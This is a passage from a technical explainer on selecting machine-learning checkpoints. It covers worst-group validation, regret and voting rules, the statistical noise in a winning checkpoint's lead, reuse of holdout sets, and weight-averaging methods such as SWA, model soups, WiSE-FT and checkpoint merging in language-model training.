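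Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found the same pattern with seven training methods on four datasets. Selecting by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. With worst-group selection, average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for plain training and 80.5% for group DRO, but group DRO fell to 65.6% when selected by average accuracy. Plain training with group labels used only for selection therefore did better on the worst group than group DRO with labels used only for training.

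A small number of labels can be enough. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to 119 examples, and JTT still reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group. With about 60 examples, that accuracy fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 labelled examples worked as well as the full set of nearly 20,000. For most products, labelling a few hundred validation examples by kind of user or request would be affordable.

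These benchmarks probably exaggerate the usual benefit, because researchers chose or built them to contain a strong shortcut and a very small group for which the shortcut fails.

### Selecting without group labels

A developer may not know which groups to label. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for selection rules that need only class labels and compares each with an oracle that stops training at the highest worst-group test accuracy. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy fell 15.0 points short of the oracle's when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy, but only 1.8 points short when it stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy.

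The difference was large on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays (30.9 points against 0.4), and negligible on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures (1.9 against 1.5). The worst class is a good substitute when the weak group belongs to a class on which the model also does badly overall, like blond men among blond people. It would miss a small group of patients in a large class that the model otherwise handles well.

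Another approach is to guess the groups from the model's behaviour, though early results were mixed. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that on CelebA, many methods that infer groups did worse than plain training without the true validation labels. Newer methods do better. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed change to the training images and marks those whose predictions flip, since a model's fit tends to be more fragile on exceptions to a shortcut. Rebalancing the training data with these marks raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels, compared with 85.8% using the true ones. *SAGE* (2026) lists another label-free method, DISC, at 88.7%.

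Accurate labels seem to matter less in training than in selection. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports that guessed labels for the training data can be quite inaccurate without doing much harm, as long as the method optimises worst-group loss on the validation set.

### Objections to the worst-set rule

A single flawed test set can determine which checkpoint the worst-set rule picks. Suppose the developer adds a fourth set with many wrong labels, on which A, B and C score 31, 30 and 29. The rule now picks A because of a one-point lead on bad data, despite C's 16-point lead on rare use. A very small set can also determine the choice, because its scores can be low by chance.

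Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (*Stylized Meta-Album*, 2025) observed this problem in image datasets with many groups. They combined K kinds of subject with K artistic styles to get K² groups, and tuned one training method using different validation scores. With 64 groups, tuning for plain accuracy gave slightly better worst-group test accuracy than tuning for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for the average accuracy of the three worst groups worked better than either when K was 4 or more.

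The same remedy works in the example, where the two lowest scores average 40.5 for A, 44 for B and 47.5 for C, so C wins again. Minimax regret also works well here, because the bad set is hard for every checkpoint and adds at most two points of regret. A developer can also require a minimum number of examples per set, or ignore differences within sampling error. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes the second approach, using a margin that grows as the worst group gets smaller.

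More data won't make a trivial set important, so the worst-set rule should cover only deployments that the developer would take seriously. Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for too broad a family of distributions produces overly pessimistic models that guard against implausible cases.

A model with better worst-group accuracy can also be worse on other metrics. In Yang and colleagues' results, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of correct predictions among all predictions of a class, measured for the class where that share is lowest. A hospital using such a model might catch more disease in a neglected group of patients but also send more healthy people for further tests, so it should also set a limit on false alarms.

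### Regret depends on the list of candidates

Adding a checkpoint D that scores 70, 60 and 80 makes minimax regret pick C instead of B, even though the scores of B and C stay the same. None of the rules picks D, but its 80 on rare use raises B's largest regret to 22, while C's stays at 18. A developer could therefore influence the result by keeping or deleting an unusual checkpoint.

One reply is to fix the list of candidates before scoring them on the sets, and to exclude checkpoints that nobody would release. If the product needs at least 75% on the familiar set, D is excluded. Another is to measure regret against a fixed reference. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) studies models that must perform nearly as well on every group as the best predictor for that group from a class chosen beforehand. A developer could similarly use a specialised model for each set as the reference.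 People can still disagree about which reference to use, but saving another checkpoint no longer changes the reference.

Choosing by maximum regret can also leave ties. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026), a study of rules for choosing medical or social treatments, simulated a case in which four rules achieved the smallest possible maximum regret. Their average performance differed widely, so it makes sense to break ties by average performance.

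### Averages depend on what the developer counts

Suppose the developer splits the rare-use set in two, say into voice messages and mixed-language requests, and every checkpoint scores the same on each as it did on the original set. The plain average over four sets is now 69.5 for A, 71 for B and 70 for C, so B wins. If the developer splits the rare-use set into three instead, C wins. The checkpoints and their answers are the same, but rare use has grown from one third of the average to one half with two rare-use sets and three fifths with three.

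Averaging also requires scores in comparable units. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticises benchmarks for treating all task metrics as if they were alike, and proposes voting rules instead. The checkpoints are ranked by their scores on each set, and each ranking counts as a ballot. In the original example, A beats B and C on two sets out of three, so A wins a majority vote. It would still win if it scored zero on rare use, because votes ignore the size of a lead.

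No voting rule avoids such problems in every case. Arrow's theorem, from the economics of elections, proves that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing one voter from deciding everything, and keeping the order of two options independent of the others. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies this to comparisons of training algorithms and quotes an earlier warning that the choice of consensus method is highly subjective. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies exceptions in which the options can be lined up so that each ranking has a single peak and falls away on either side, which makes majority voting consistent. A, B and C can be lined up this way, but the vote still ignores how badly A does on rare use.

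The better reply is to weight uses rather than benchmarks. If the developer decides that rare use counts for 40%, splitting it into three sets gives each a third of that 40%, and B wins however many sets there are. For measures in different units, *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) advises defining a normalised or weighted score before ranking models, and choosing between them according to the product's goal. If the developer also publishes the score on each set, customers with different needs can recalculate the total using their own weights. A clinic that expects mostly rare cases could then see that it should ask for C.

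## How much of a checkpoint's lead is noise

The rules for combining scores treat each score as exact, but the highest score in a group usually owes something to luck.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose ten checkpoints would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and the developer tests them on 500. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

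√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points.

If all ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.2 points, above the true value. With a true value of 70%, the developer will typically see a top score of about 73.2%.

Checkpoints from one run share most of their training and tend to fail on the same questions. An easy set of questions therefore raises all ten scores together without changing their order. If the correlation between the checkpoints' results is ρ, the winner's average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on about 10% of questions, and the excess halves to 1.6 points.

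Real checkpoints differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is usually real. If the true differences and the luck both follow a bell curve, the real share is on average

σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(noise)),

where σ(true) is the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true accuracies and σ(noise) is that of the luck that differs between them. Suppose σ(true) is 1 point. With independent errors on 500 questions, only about a fifth of the lead is real. With the shared errors above, about half of it is.

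### The lead on fresh questions

Chang and colleagues measured this effect in 75 fine-tuning runs. They randomly split the test questions in half 200 times. For each split, they found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led the last one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Both halves came from the same test sets, so the lead shrank without any change of distribution.

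They also tested how much a separate validation set helps, using three selection signals. The first is the accuracy of a checkpoint's generated answers. The second is agreement, which is how often a checkpoint gives the most common answer among all the checkpoints in its run. Agreement can be computed without knowing the correct answers. The third is validation loss. The table shows how many points of test accuracy selecting by each signal gained or lost compared with keeping the last checkpoint.

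| Selection signal | Mathematics, 32 validation examples | Mathematics, 305–313 examples | Commonsense, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of generated answers | −0.31 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Validation loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.96 |

More validation data improved checkpoint selection. In mathematics, going from 32 examples to the full set gained 0.32 points when selecting by generated answers and 0.29 when selecting by agreement. On commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 examples gained 0.87 points with generated answers and 0.27 with agreement. With the full sets, selecting by either signal gave better checkpoints than selecting by loss, by 0.7 to 1.1 points.

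However, neither signal clearly beat the last checkpoint. For generated answers, the 95% interval is −0.33 to 0.35 in mathematics and −0.06 to 0.22 on commonsense questions. Choosing by loss was worse than making no choice, and both of its intervals in the full-data columns exclude zero.

The commonsense result is the stronger evidence because Chang and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before training those 12 runs, whereas the mathematics result comes from reanalysing existing runs. Neither result shows that the last checkpoint is always as good as any other. In the 19 mathematics configurations, choosing by generated answers did better than taking the last checkpoint in 9 and worse in 10. The runs were also short, and their learning rate fell steadily, which may favour the last checkpoint because the weights barely move near the end. The last checkpoint would be a very poor choice in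 a run that collapses.

### A bound for all candidates at once

A developer can calculate how wrong the scores might be before seeing them. For one checkpoint fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its measured accuracy Â on n examples is more than ε away from its true accuracy A:

P(|Â − A| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With T checkpoints, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most the sum of T such terms, 2T exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability α and solving for ε gives

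ε = √(ln(2T/α) / 2n).

Liu and colleagues use a version for accuracy averaged over E domains, with nₑ examples from domain e. In percentage points, it is

r = 100 √((ln(2T/α) / 2E²) Σ 1/nₑ).

One of their runs has 51 checkpoints. With three domains of 500 examples each and 95% confidence, ln(2T/α) is ln(2,040), or 7.62, and r is about 5 points. The developer can be 95% confident that all 51 scores are within about 5 points of their true values, but the checkpoint with the highest score could still be up to about 10 points worse than the best checkpoint.

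The bound is pessimistic because it covers every possible pattern of errors and ignores the errors that checkpoints share. It is more useful for showing how the margin changes with more examples or more checkpoints. Ten times as many checkpoints would widen the margin only from 5.0 to 5.8 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many examples, and reducing it to one point would take about 38,000 examples.

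The bound also requires that the checkpoints do not depend on the validation data. The bound holds if the developer trains once, saves 51 checkpoints and then scores them, however many ways the developer ranks them afterwards. It no longer covers new checkpoints if the developer looks at the scores, changes the data mixture and trains again, because those checkpoints depend on the validation set.

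### Using the same validation set again and again

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated use of the same test can inflate a score. If someone submits 400 sets of random answers to a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions, about half the sets will score above 50% by luck. By a rough calculation, combining those sets by majority vote would give a score of about 57% on this test, compared with about 52% for the best single set. On new questions, the combined answers would still be right only half the time.

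The inflation from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. When all the candidates are fixed in advance, it grows only with √(log k / n). Developers can get a similar effect without submitting random answers if they keep every small change to the data or settings that raises the validation score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The developer therefore never sees small lucky gains and can't build on them. One version sets the margin to s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on each question. For two checkpoints that differ on 10% of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.4 points.

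Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout set. The developer submits each model to a program called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score.
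3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The developer learns very little about the holdout set as long as the training score is accurate. A neural network's training score is often inaccurate because the network can memorise its training examples. But the guarantee holds for any source of first estimates, so a developer could use the validation score in step 1 and keep the sealed test set as the holdout.

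In theory, the program can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them count against the budget. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for 100 queries, a budget of five, and answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 28 million holdout examples. The method may work with far fewer, but a developer with a few thousand examples can't rely on the proof.

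### How much harm reuse has done

The worst cases may be rare in practice. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by closely following the procedure that produced the original test images, which researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting quirks of the old images, the gains of later models should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder.

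Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test set may do little harm if researchers only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, because they are in effect already following the Ladder mechanism.

This is reassuring about large improvements, but less so about close candidates. The model that ranked first on the old images, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, while the fourth-ranked model, with 82.5%, came first. Many checkpoint choices depend on gaps of that size.

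It is also unclear how far the ImageNet result applies to language models, and Olmo Hybrid's mixed results on held-out benchmarks are too little evidence to settle this. Test questions from language benchmarks can also end up in the training text. To reduce this risk, Ettinger and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that shared at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences, except for some false alarms, though this method could still miss reworded questions.

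### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Scores also vary because training keeps changing the model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on the same set of science questions, ARC Challenge, varied within a range of 1.7 points.

They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing power;

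noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one run.

Suppose a group of models scores between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 45%, and the late checkpoints of one run have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around 45%. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22, the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether this ratio matters, using models of several sizes trained on 25 collections of text. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that small models ranked in the same order as models with one billion parameters. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

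They tested three ways to improve the ratio. One was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only 16 subjects of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so a low ratio can be a sign of bad questions.

Another way to reduce the noise is to average each model's scores over its last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. A developer comparing two training runs can do the same, so that the choice doesn't depend on one lucky checkpoint.

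The third is to replace accuracy with bits per byte, which is the loss on the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the table, the ratios are for one-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy measures how well 150-million-parameter models predicted the order of the larger ones.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
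|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51.0% | 88.6 | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 7.0 | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68.3% | 41.8 | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 73.3% | 8.8 | 72.7% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the small models' usual scores predicted the order of the large models about as well as a coin toss. Bits per byte did far better, but decision accuracy uses the same measure for the small and large models. The result therefore shows that the order by bits per byte is stable as models grow, not that it predicts which large model gets more questions right. Low noise isn't enough to make a signal useful. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the checkpoints picked by loss were almost equally good with 32 examples and with 300, but they were consistently worse than the last checkpoint.

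Heineman and colleagues count the differences between late checkpoints as noise, but a developer choosing among late checkpoints hopes to exploit those differences. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio is therefore good for comparing training data, but may not be able to separate two neighbouring checkpoints.

### How Olmo 3's developers used the analysis

Ettinger and colleagues calculated these ratios from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and ten outside models trained with similar amounts of compute. They then switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full benchmarks where they could. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no", which more questions would not have fixed. They also removed CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, from the coding average because it made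 the average too noisy, even though it tests a useful skill.

When 14 fine-tuned models were each run three times on every test, the standard deviation between runs averaged 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.16 points on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts.

These figures help interpret results for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, whose checkpoint from before reinforcement learning beat the released model on several tests. The checkpoint led by 2.4 points on GPQA and 1.0 on PopQA. Each score is an average of three runs, so the GPQA lead is about two standard errors and the PopQA lead nearly eight. The PopQA lead, though smaller, is therefore much less likely to come from random variation in the models' answers.

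Repeated runs on the same questions can't measure how much of a checkpoint's lead depends on the choice of questions. AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year. The earlier checkpoint led by 3.0 points on AIME 2024 but trailed by 1.9 points on AIME 2025.

### Checking a lead before acting on it

**Comparing checkpoints question by question can reduce the standard error of the lead.** Suppose checkpoints A and B take the same 500-question test. Only A is right on 32 questions and only B is right on 18, so A leads by 2.8 points. A paired comparison uses only the 50 questions where the results differ, and gives a standard error of 1.4 points. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 2.9 points for checkpoints scoring near 70%, which makes the lead look like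 noise.

Even that is too generous if A was the best of ten candidates and B was the last checkpoint, because any of nine candidates could have beaten B by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5% cut-off by nine, giving about 0.6%, and A's lead is far from significant at that level. Blum and Hardt applied paired tests to the top ten entries in a real machine-learning competition, using data that had not determined their ranking. After a correction of this kind, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the winner.

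The same check applies to each held-out set and matters most for small ones. In the earlier example with three checkpoints, C scored 66% on rare uses and B scored 58%. If the rare-use set has only 100 questions, the unpaired standard error of that 8-point difference is about 7 points, so a worst-set rule could easily pick C by chance.

The sealed test set provides fresh questions for testing the winner, but it may have to be large. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of questions, a one-point lead equals two standard errors only with about 4,000 questions, and a half-point lead needs about 16,000.

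The last checkpoint is a sensible baseline. If the checkpoint that scored highest in a healthy run doesn't beat the last one on fresh questions, the developer probably loses little by keeping the last one.

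## Averaging checkpoints instead of picking one

When several checkpoints score about equally well, the developer can average their weights instead of picking one. The averaged model is the same size as each original and takes the same compute to run. It often performs better than any of them, especially on data unlike the training data. The developer still has to decide which checkpoints to average and how much each one should count.

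### When the average is a working model

A checkpoint is a long list of numbers, so the average of M checkpoints takes the mean at each position in the list:

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M.

It isn't obvious that averaging weights should work, because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. For example, a tiny network with two weights, a and b, might output a × b × input. It multiplies its input by 6 both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = −2 and b = −3. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

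Averaging works much better when the two networks have similar weights. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and weights of 2.2 and 2.8 multiply it by 6.16. The averaged weights, 2.1 and 2.9, multiply it by 6.09, almost exactly the mean of 6.08.

Large networks behave similarly. If two image networks start training from different random weights, averaging their trained weights may produce a network that does no better than guessing, even when both originals are accurate. One reason is that the two networks can store the same feature in different places. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models built on different base models need their neurons matched before merging.

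Checkpoints that share a starting point usually avoid this problem. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint often lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss is low. The loss then stays low along the straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate can still move a model out of the basin. The developer can check for this by measuring the loss at a few points along the line.

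The older alternative is an ensemble, which runs every model on each input and averages their predictions. This works even if the models have nothing in common, but running ten models takes ten times as much compute as running one. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that averaging weights approximates averaging predictions when the models' weights are close together. If the models differ only in their last layer, the two methods give exactly the same raw scores.

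### Four methods

**Stochastic weight averaging** (SWA) uses checkpoints from one run. The learning rate stays fairly high or goes up and down, so the weights keep moving, and the program updates a running mean at regular intervals:

θ_avg ← (n θ_avg + θ_new) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of checkpoints already in the mean. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) describes the motivation: training often moves around a region of good models but rarely reaches its centre, and the mean lies closer to the centre.

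**SWAD** is a version for small datasets, where a network can start to overfit within a few passes through the data. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average the weights after every training step and use validation loss to decide where the averaging starts and stops:

1. Start at the first loss value that is the lowest of three consecutive values, counting from itself.
2. Stop once six consecutive values are more than 1.3 times the loss at the start.
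3. Average all the weights in between.

If the losses are 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.41, averaging starts at 0.40. It stops when six values in a row exceed 0.52.

**Model soups** combine separate fine-tuning runs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, start from the usual search over training settings, which leaves a developer with many fine-tuned models and normally ends with all but one discarded. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup is more selective:

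1. Sort the models by validation accuracy, best first, and put the best one in the soup.
2. Add the next model and measure the validation accuracy of the new average.
3. Keep the model in the soup if accuracy did not fall, and otherwise take it out.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

**WiSE-FT** mixes a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, which can already classify photographs without further training. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP more accurate on ImageNet but often less accurate on other kinds of picture. They therefore use

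θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ is the original model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

The table shows accuracy for each method. The SWA and SWAD rows use PACS, with one of its four domains left out of training. In the CLIP rows, OOD accuracy is the average over five ImageNet variants, including sketches and objects in unusual settings. For the soups, the single model is the one with the best ImageNet accuracy out of 72 models.

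| Method | ID, single model | ID, averaged | OOD, single model | OOD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 96.6% | 97.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| SWAD | 96.6% | 97.7% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Uniform soup (smaller CLIP) | 80.4% | 80.0% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup (smaller CLIP) | 80.4% | 81.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 (larger CLIP) | 86.2% | 86.8% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

OOD accuracy rose in every row, and by more than ID accuracy. WiSE-FT gained the most and also beat the original CLIP model, which scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 73.4% on the variants. On six further shifts, including satellite and wildlife images, WiSE-FT gained 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most 0.3 points of ID accuracy.

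Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains 3.6 points over plain training across five benchmarks, but they trained three times as long on the largest one. When they reran plain training themselves, including the longer schedule, it averaged 64.2% rather than 63.3%, which reduces SWAD's gain to 2.7 points. That is still a large improvement for a method that leaves training unchanged.

Gains also shrink when the single model is already very good. For a much larger image network, a greedy soup of 14 of 58 models raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and average accuracy on the variants from 84.38% to 85.02%. On four text-classification tasks with BERT, greedy soups gained 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and nothing on the other two.

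### Why OOD accuracy can gain more

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* splits the expected error of an average of M models into four parts:

error ≈ bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M + locality term.

Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over many training runs. Variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, and covariance measures how much the runs' errors overlap. The locality term grows as the models move apart in weight space, and averaging the weights of distant models no longer resembles averaging their predictions.

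Suppose we average ten models, the covariance between them is half the variance, and the locality term is negligible. The average then keeps 55% of the variance and all of the squared bias. If squared bias is 3 and variance is 2 on familiar data, the error falls from 5 to 4.1. If both are 10 on unfamiliar data, it falls from 20 to 15.5. Averaging removes 45% of the variance in each case, so the error falls more on the unfamiliar data because the variance there is larger.

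This is realistic for some shifts, such as pixelated photographs, where D'Amour and colleagues' retrained networks differed most. The gain would probably be small for shifts where the seed made little difference.

Averaging does not remove bias, the error that all the models share. If every checkpoint identifies cows by the grass, their average will too. This limits the benefit of averaging checkpoints from one run, because they have seen the same data and probably learned the same shortcuts. The models in a soup may have more varied errors if they were trained with different settings, but they still share the training data.

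Cha and colleagues instead attribute the gain to flatness. They prove that error on a new domain is below the sum of three terms: the worst training loss within some distance of the chosen weights, a measure of how different the domains are, and a statistical margin. The first term is small in a flat region. SWAD found flatter regions than the other methods they tested. But SAM, a training method designed to find flat regions, raised OOD accuracy on PACS by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Flatness alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain.

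Better ID accuracy doesn't explain it either. In the same comparison, CutMix, which trains on pictures pasted together from two photographs, raised ID accuracy by 1.0 point, almost as much as SWAD, but lowered OOD accuracy by 1.5 points.

WiSE-FT probably has a further advantage because its two models learned from different data. In a version that fine-tuned only the last layer, the original model was more confident on most of the shifted images, while the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the combined model tended to follow the one that was stronger on that kind of image.

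### What the developer still has to choose

Each method replaces the choice of one checkpoint with another choice, and developers usually make that choice with ID data as well.

In the soup experiments, the greedy method kept 5 of the 72 CLIP models because they helped on held-out ImageNet photographs. The greedy soup was better than the uniform soup on ImageNet but 0.7 points worse on the variants. Adding the models in random order instead of best first gave slightly lower ImageNet accuracy and slightly higher accuracy on the variants. Selecting by ID accuracy therefore still lowers OOD accuracy a little, but much less than it can when the developer keeps one model. The two best single models were 0.5 points apart on ImageNet but 4 points apart on the variants.

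The SWAD paper describes its method as free of model selection, but the method's thresholds came from a search on validation data. The paper also tests a version that uses whichever stretch of training gives the highest validation accuracy. Across PACS and a second benchmark, this version's OOD accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 83.0% for the standard rule. The standard rule seems to work better because it fits the validation set less closely.

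For WiSE-FT, the choice is α. Wortsman and colleagues publish results for 21 values. These are some of them for a medium-sized CLIP model:

| α | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.40 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.65 | 82.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.75 | 82.6% | 59.8% |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

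A developer who looks only at ImageNet will choose an α between 0.65 and 0.75, where accuracy stays at 82.6%. But accuracy on the variants falls by 1.6 points as α rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so 0.65 is the better choice.

A developer who can estimate w, the share of deployment inputs that will resemble the variants, can choose the α with the highest expected accuracy, which is (1 − w) × ImageNet accuracy + w × variant accuracy. At w = 0.2, expected accuracy is 78.4% for α = 0.65, 78.0% for 0.50 and 77.1% for 0.40, so 0.65 is best. At w = 0.8, the figures are 65.6%, 66.7% and 66.9%, so 0.40 is best. Among these three values, 0.50 is best when w is between about 0.36 and 0.71.

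A developer with no such estimate and no shifted data could decide to give up at most one point of ImageNet accuracy and take the smallest α that allows it. The minimum acceptable accuracy is then 81.6%, which gives α = 0.50. Compared with α = 0.65, this lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet and raises it by 1.6 on the variants. The rule assumes that moving towards the original model helps on unfamiliar data, which holds in this table down to about α = 0.40.

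The average over five variants also hides differences in the best α between them. The best α was 0.70 on a newly collected copy of ImageNet, but between 0.25 and 0.30 on a collection of photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong. The best α therefore depends on how deployment differs from training, as the best checkpoint does.

Even so, setting α is probably less risky than setting the learning rate by ID accuracy. In the same study, models trained with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points under shift. Trying a new α also requires only an evaluation, whereas trying a new learning rate requires another training run. Wortsman and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about deployment.

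That default can fail. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a middle value was no longer close to the best for its own fine-tuning method, and suggests that the fine-tuned weights may have left the original model's basin. There is also little reason to expect that mixing in the original model will add useful knowledge if that model cannot do the task. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), CLIP without fine-tuning scored 50.5% ID and 51.6% OOD on the tumour images from Camelyon17, about what guessing would give.

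### Merging during language-model training

Language model developers usually call weight averaging "merging". *WSM* (2025) distinguishes between combining models with different specialities and averaging checkpoints from one run to reduce training noise. Averaging checkpoints from one run can replace part of the training schedule.

Normally a developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes the last updates smaller. Averaging checkpoints has a similar effect. Suppose a run saves four checkpoints, and u₂, u₃ and u₄ are the changes from each one to the next. The mean of the four is

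θ₁ + ¾u₂ + ½u₃ + ¼u₄.

Later changes count for less in the average, as they would if the learning rate had been falling. The match is only approximate, because smaller steps would have taken the run through different model weights and so produced different updates. *WSM* shows how to convert common learning rate schedules into averaging weights. A developer can then train at a constant learning rate and decide afterwards how gradual a decline to imitate, without retraining.

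Developers differ on how much weight to give each checkpoint. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that averages the last six checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on recent ones. The weights come from a formula based on 1 − √(age), where age runs from 0 for the newest checkpoint to 1 for the oldest. In the version of the formula in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), six evenly spaced checkpoints would get weights of about 0%, 5%, 10%, 16%, 25% and 44%, from oldest to newest. The A.X K2 report says that merging consistently gave a stronger model than any single one of the merged checkpoints.

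Other results favour equal weights. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses them as its baseline because they gave lower and steadier validation loss than weights that decrease with checkpoint age. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* compared several methods on 25 checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate and also found an advantage for simple averaging. The best weights probably depend on how fast the model is still improving. Old checkpoints pull the average towards earlier, worse weights when the model is improving quickly, but they help cancel noise when it is mostly moving around at random.

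Ettinger and colleagues merged checkpoints at three stages of training Olmo 3. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, they ran the middle stage of training twice with different seeds and averaged the resulting checkpoints. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and the merge scored 69.7. (The report's text gives the gain over the second run as 1.6 points, but its table shows 4.3.) Gains in other areas were mostly below one point. They also averaged the last three checkpoints of the stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. After supervised fine-tuning, they merged two checkpoints trained with different learning rates, so they did not have to choose between the two rates.

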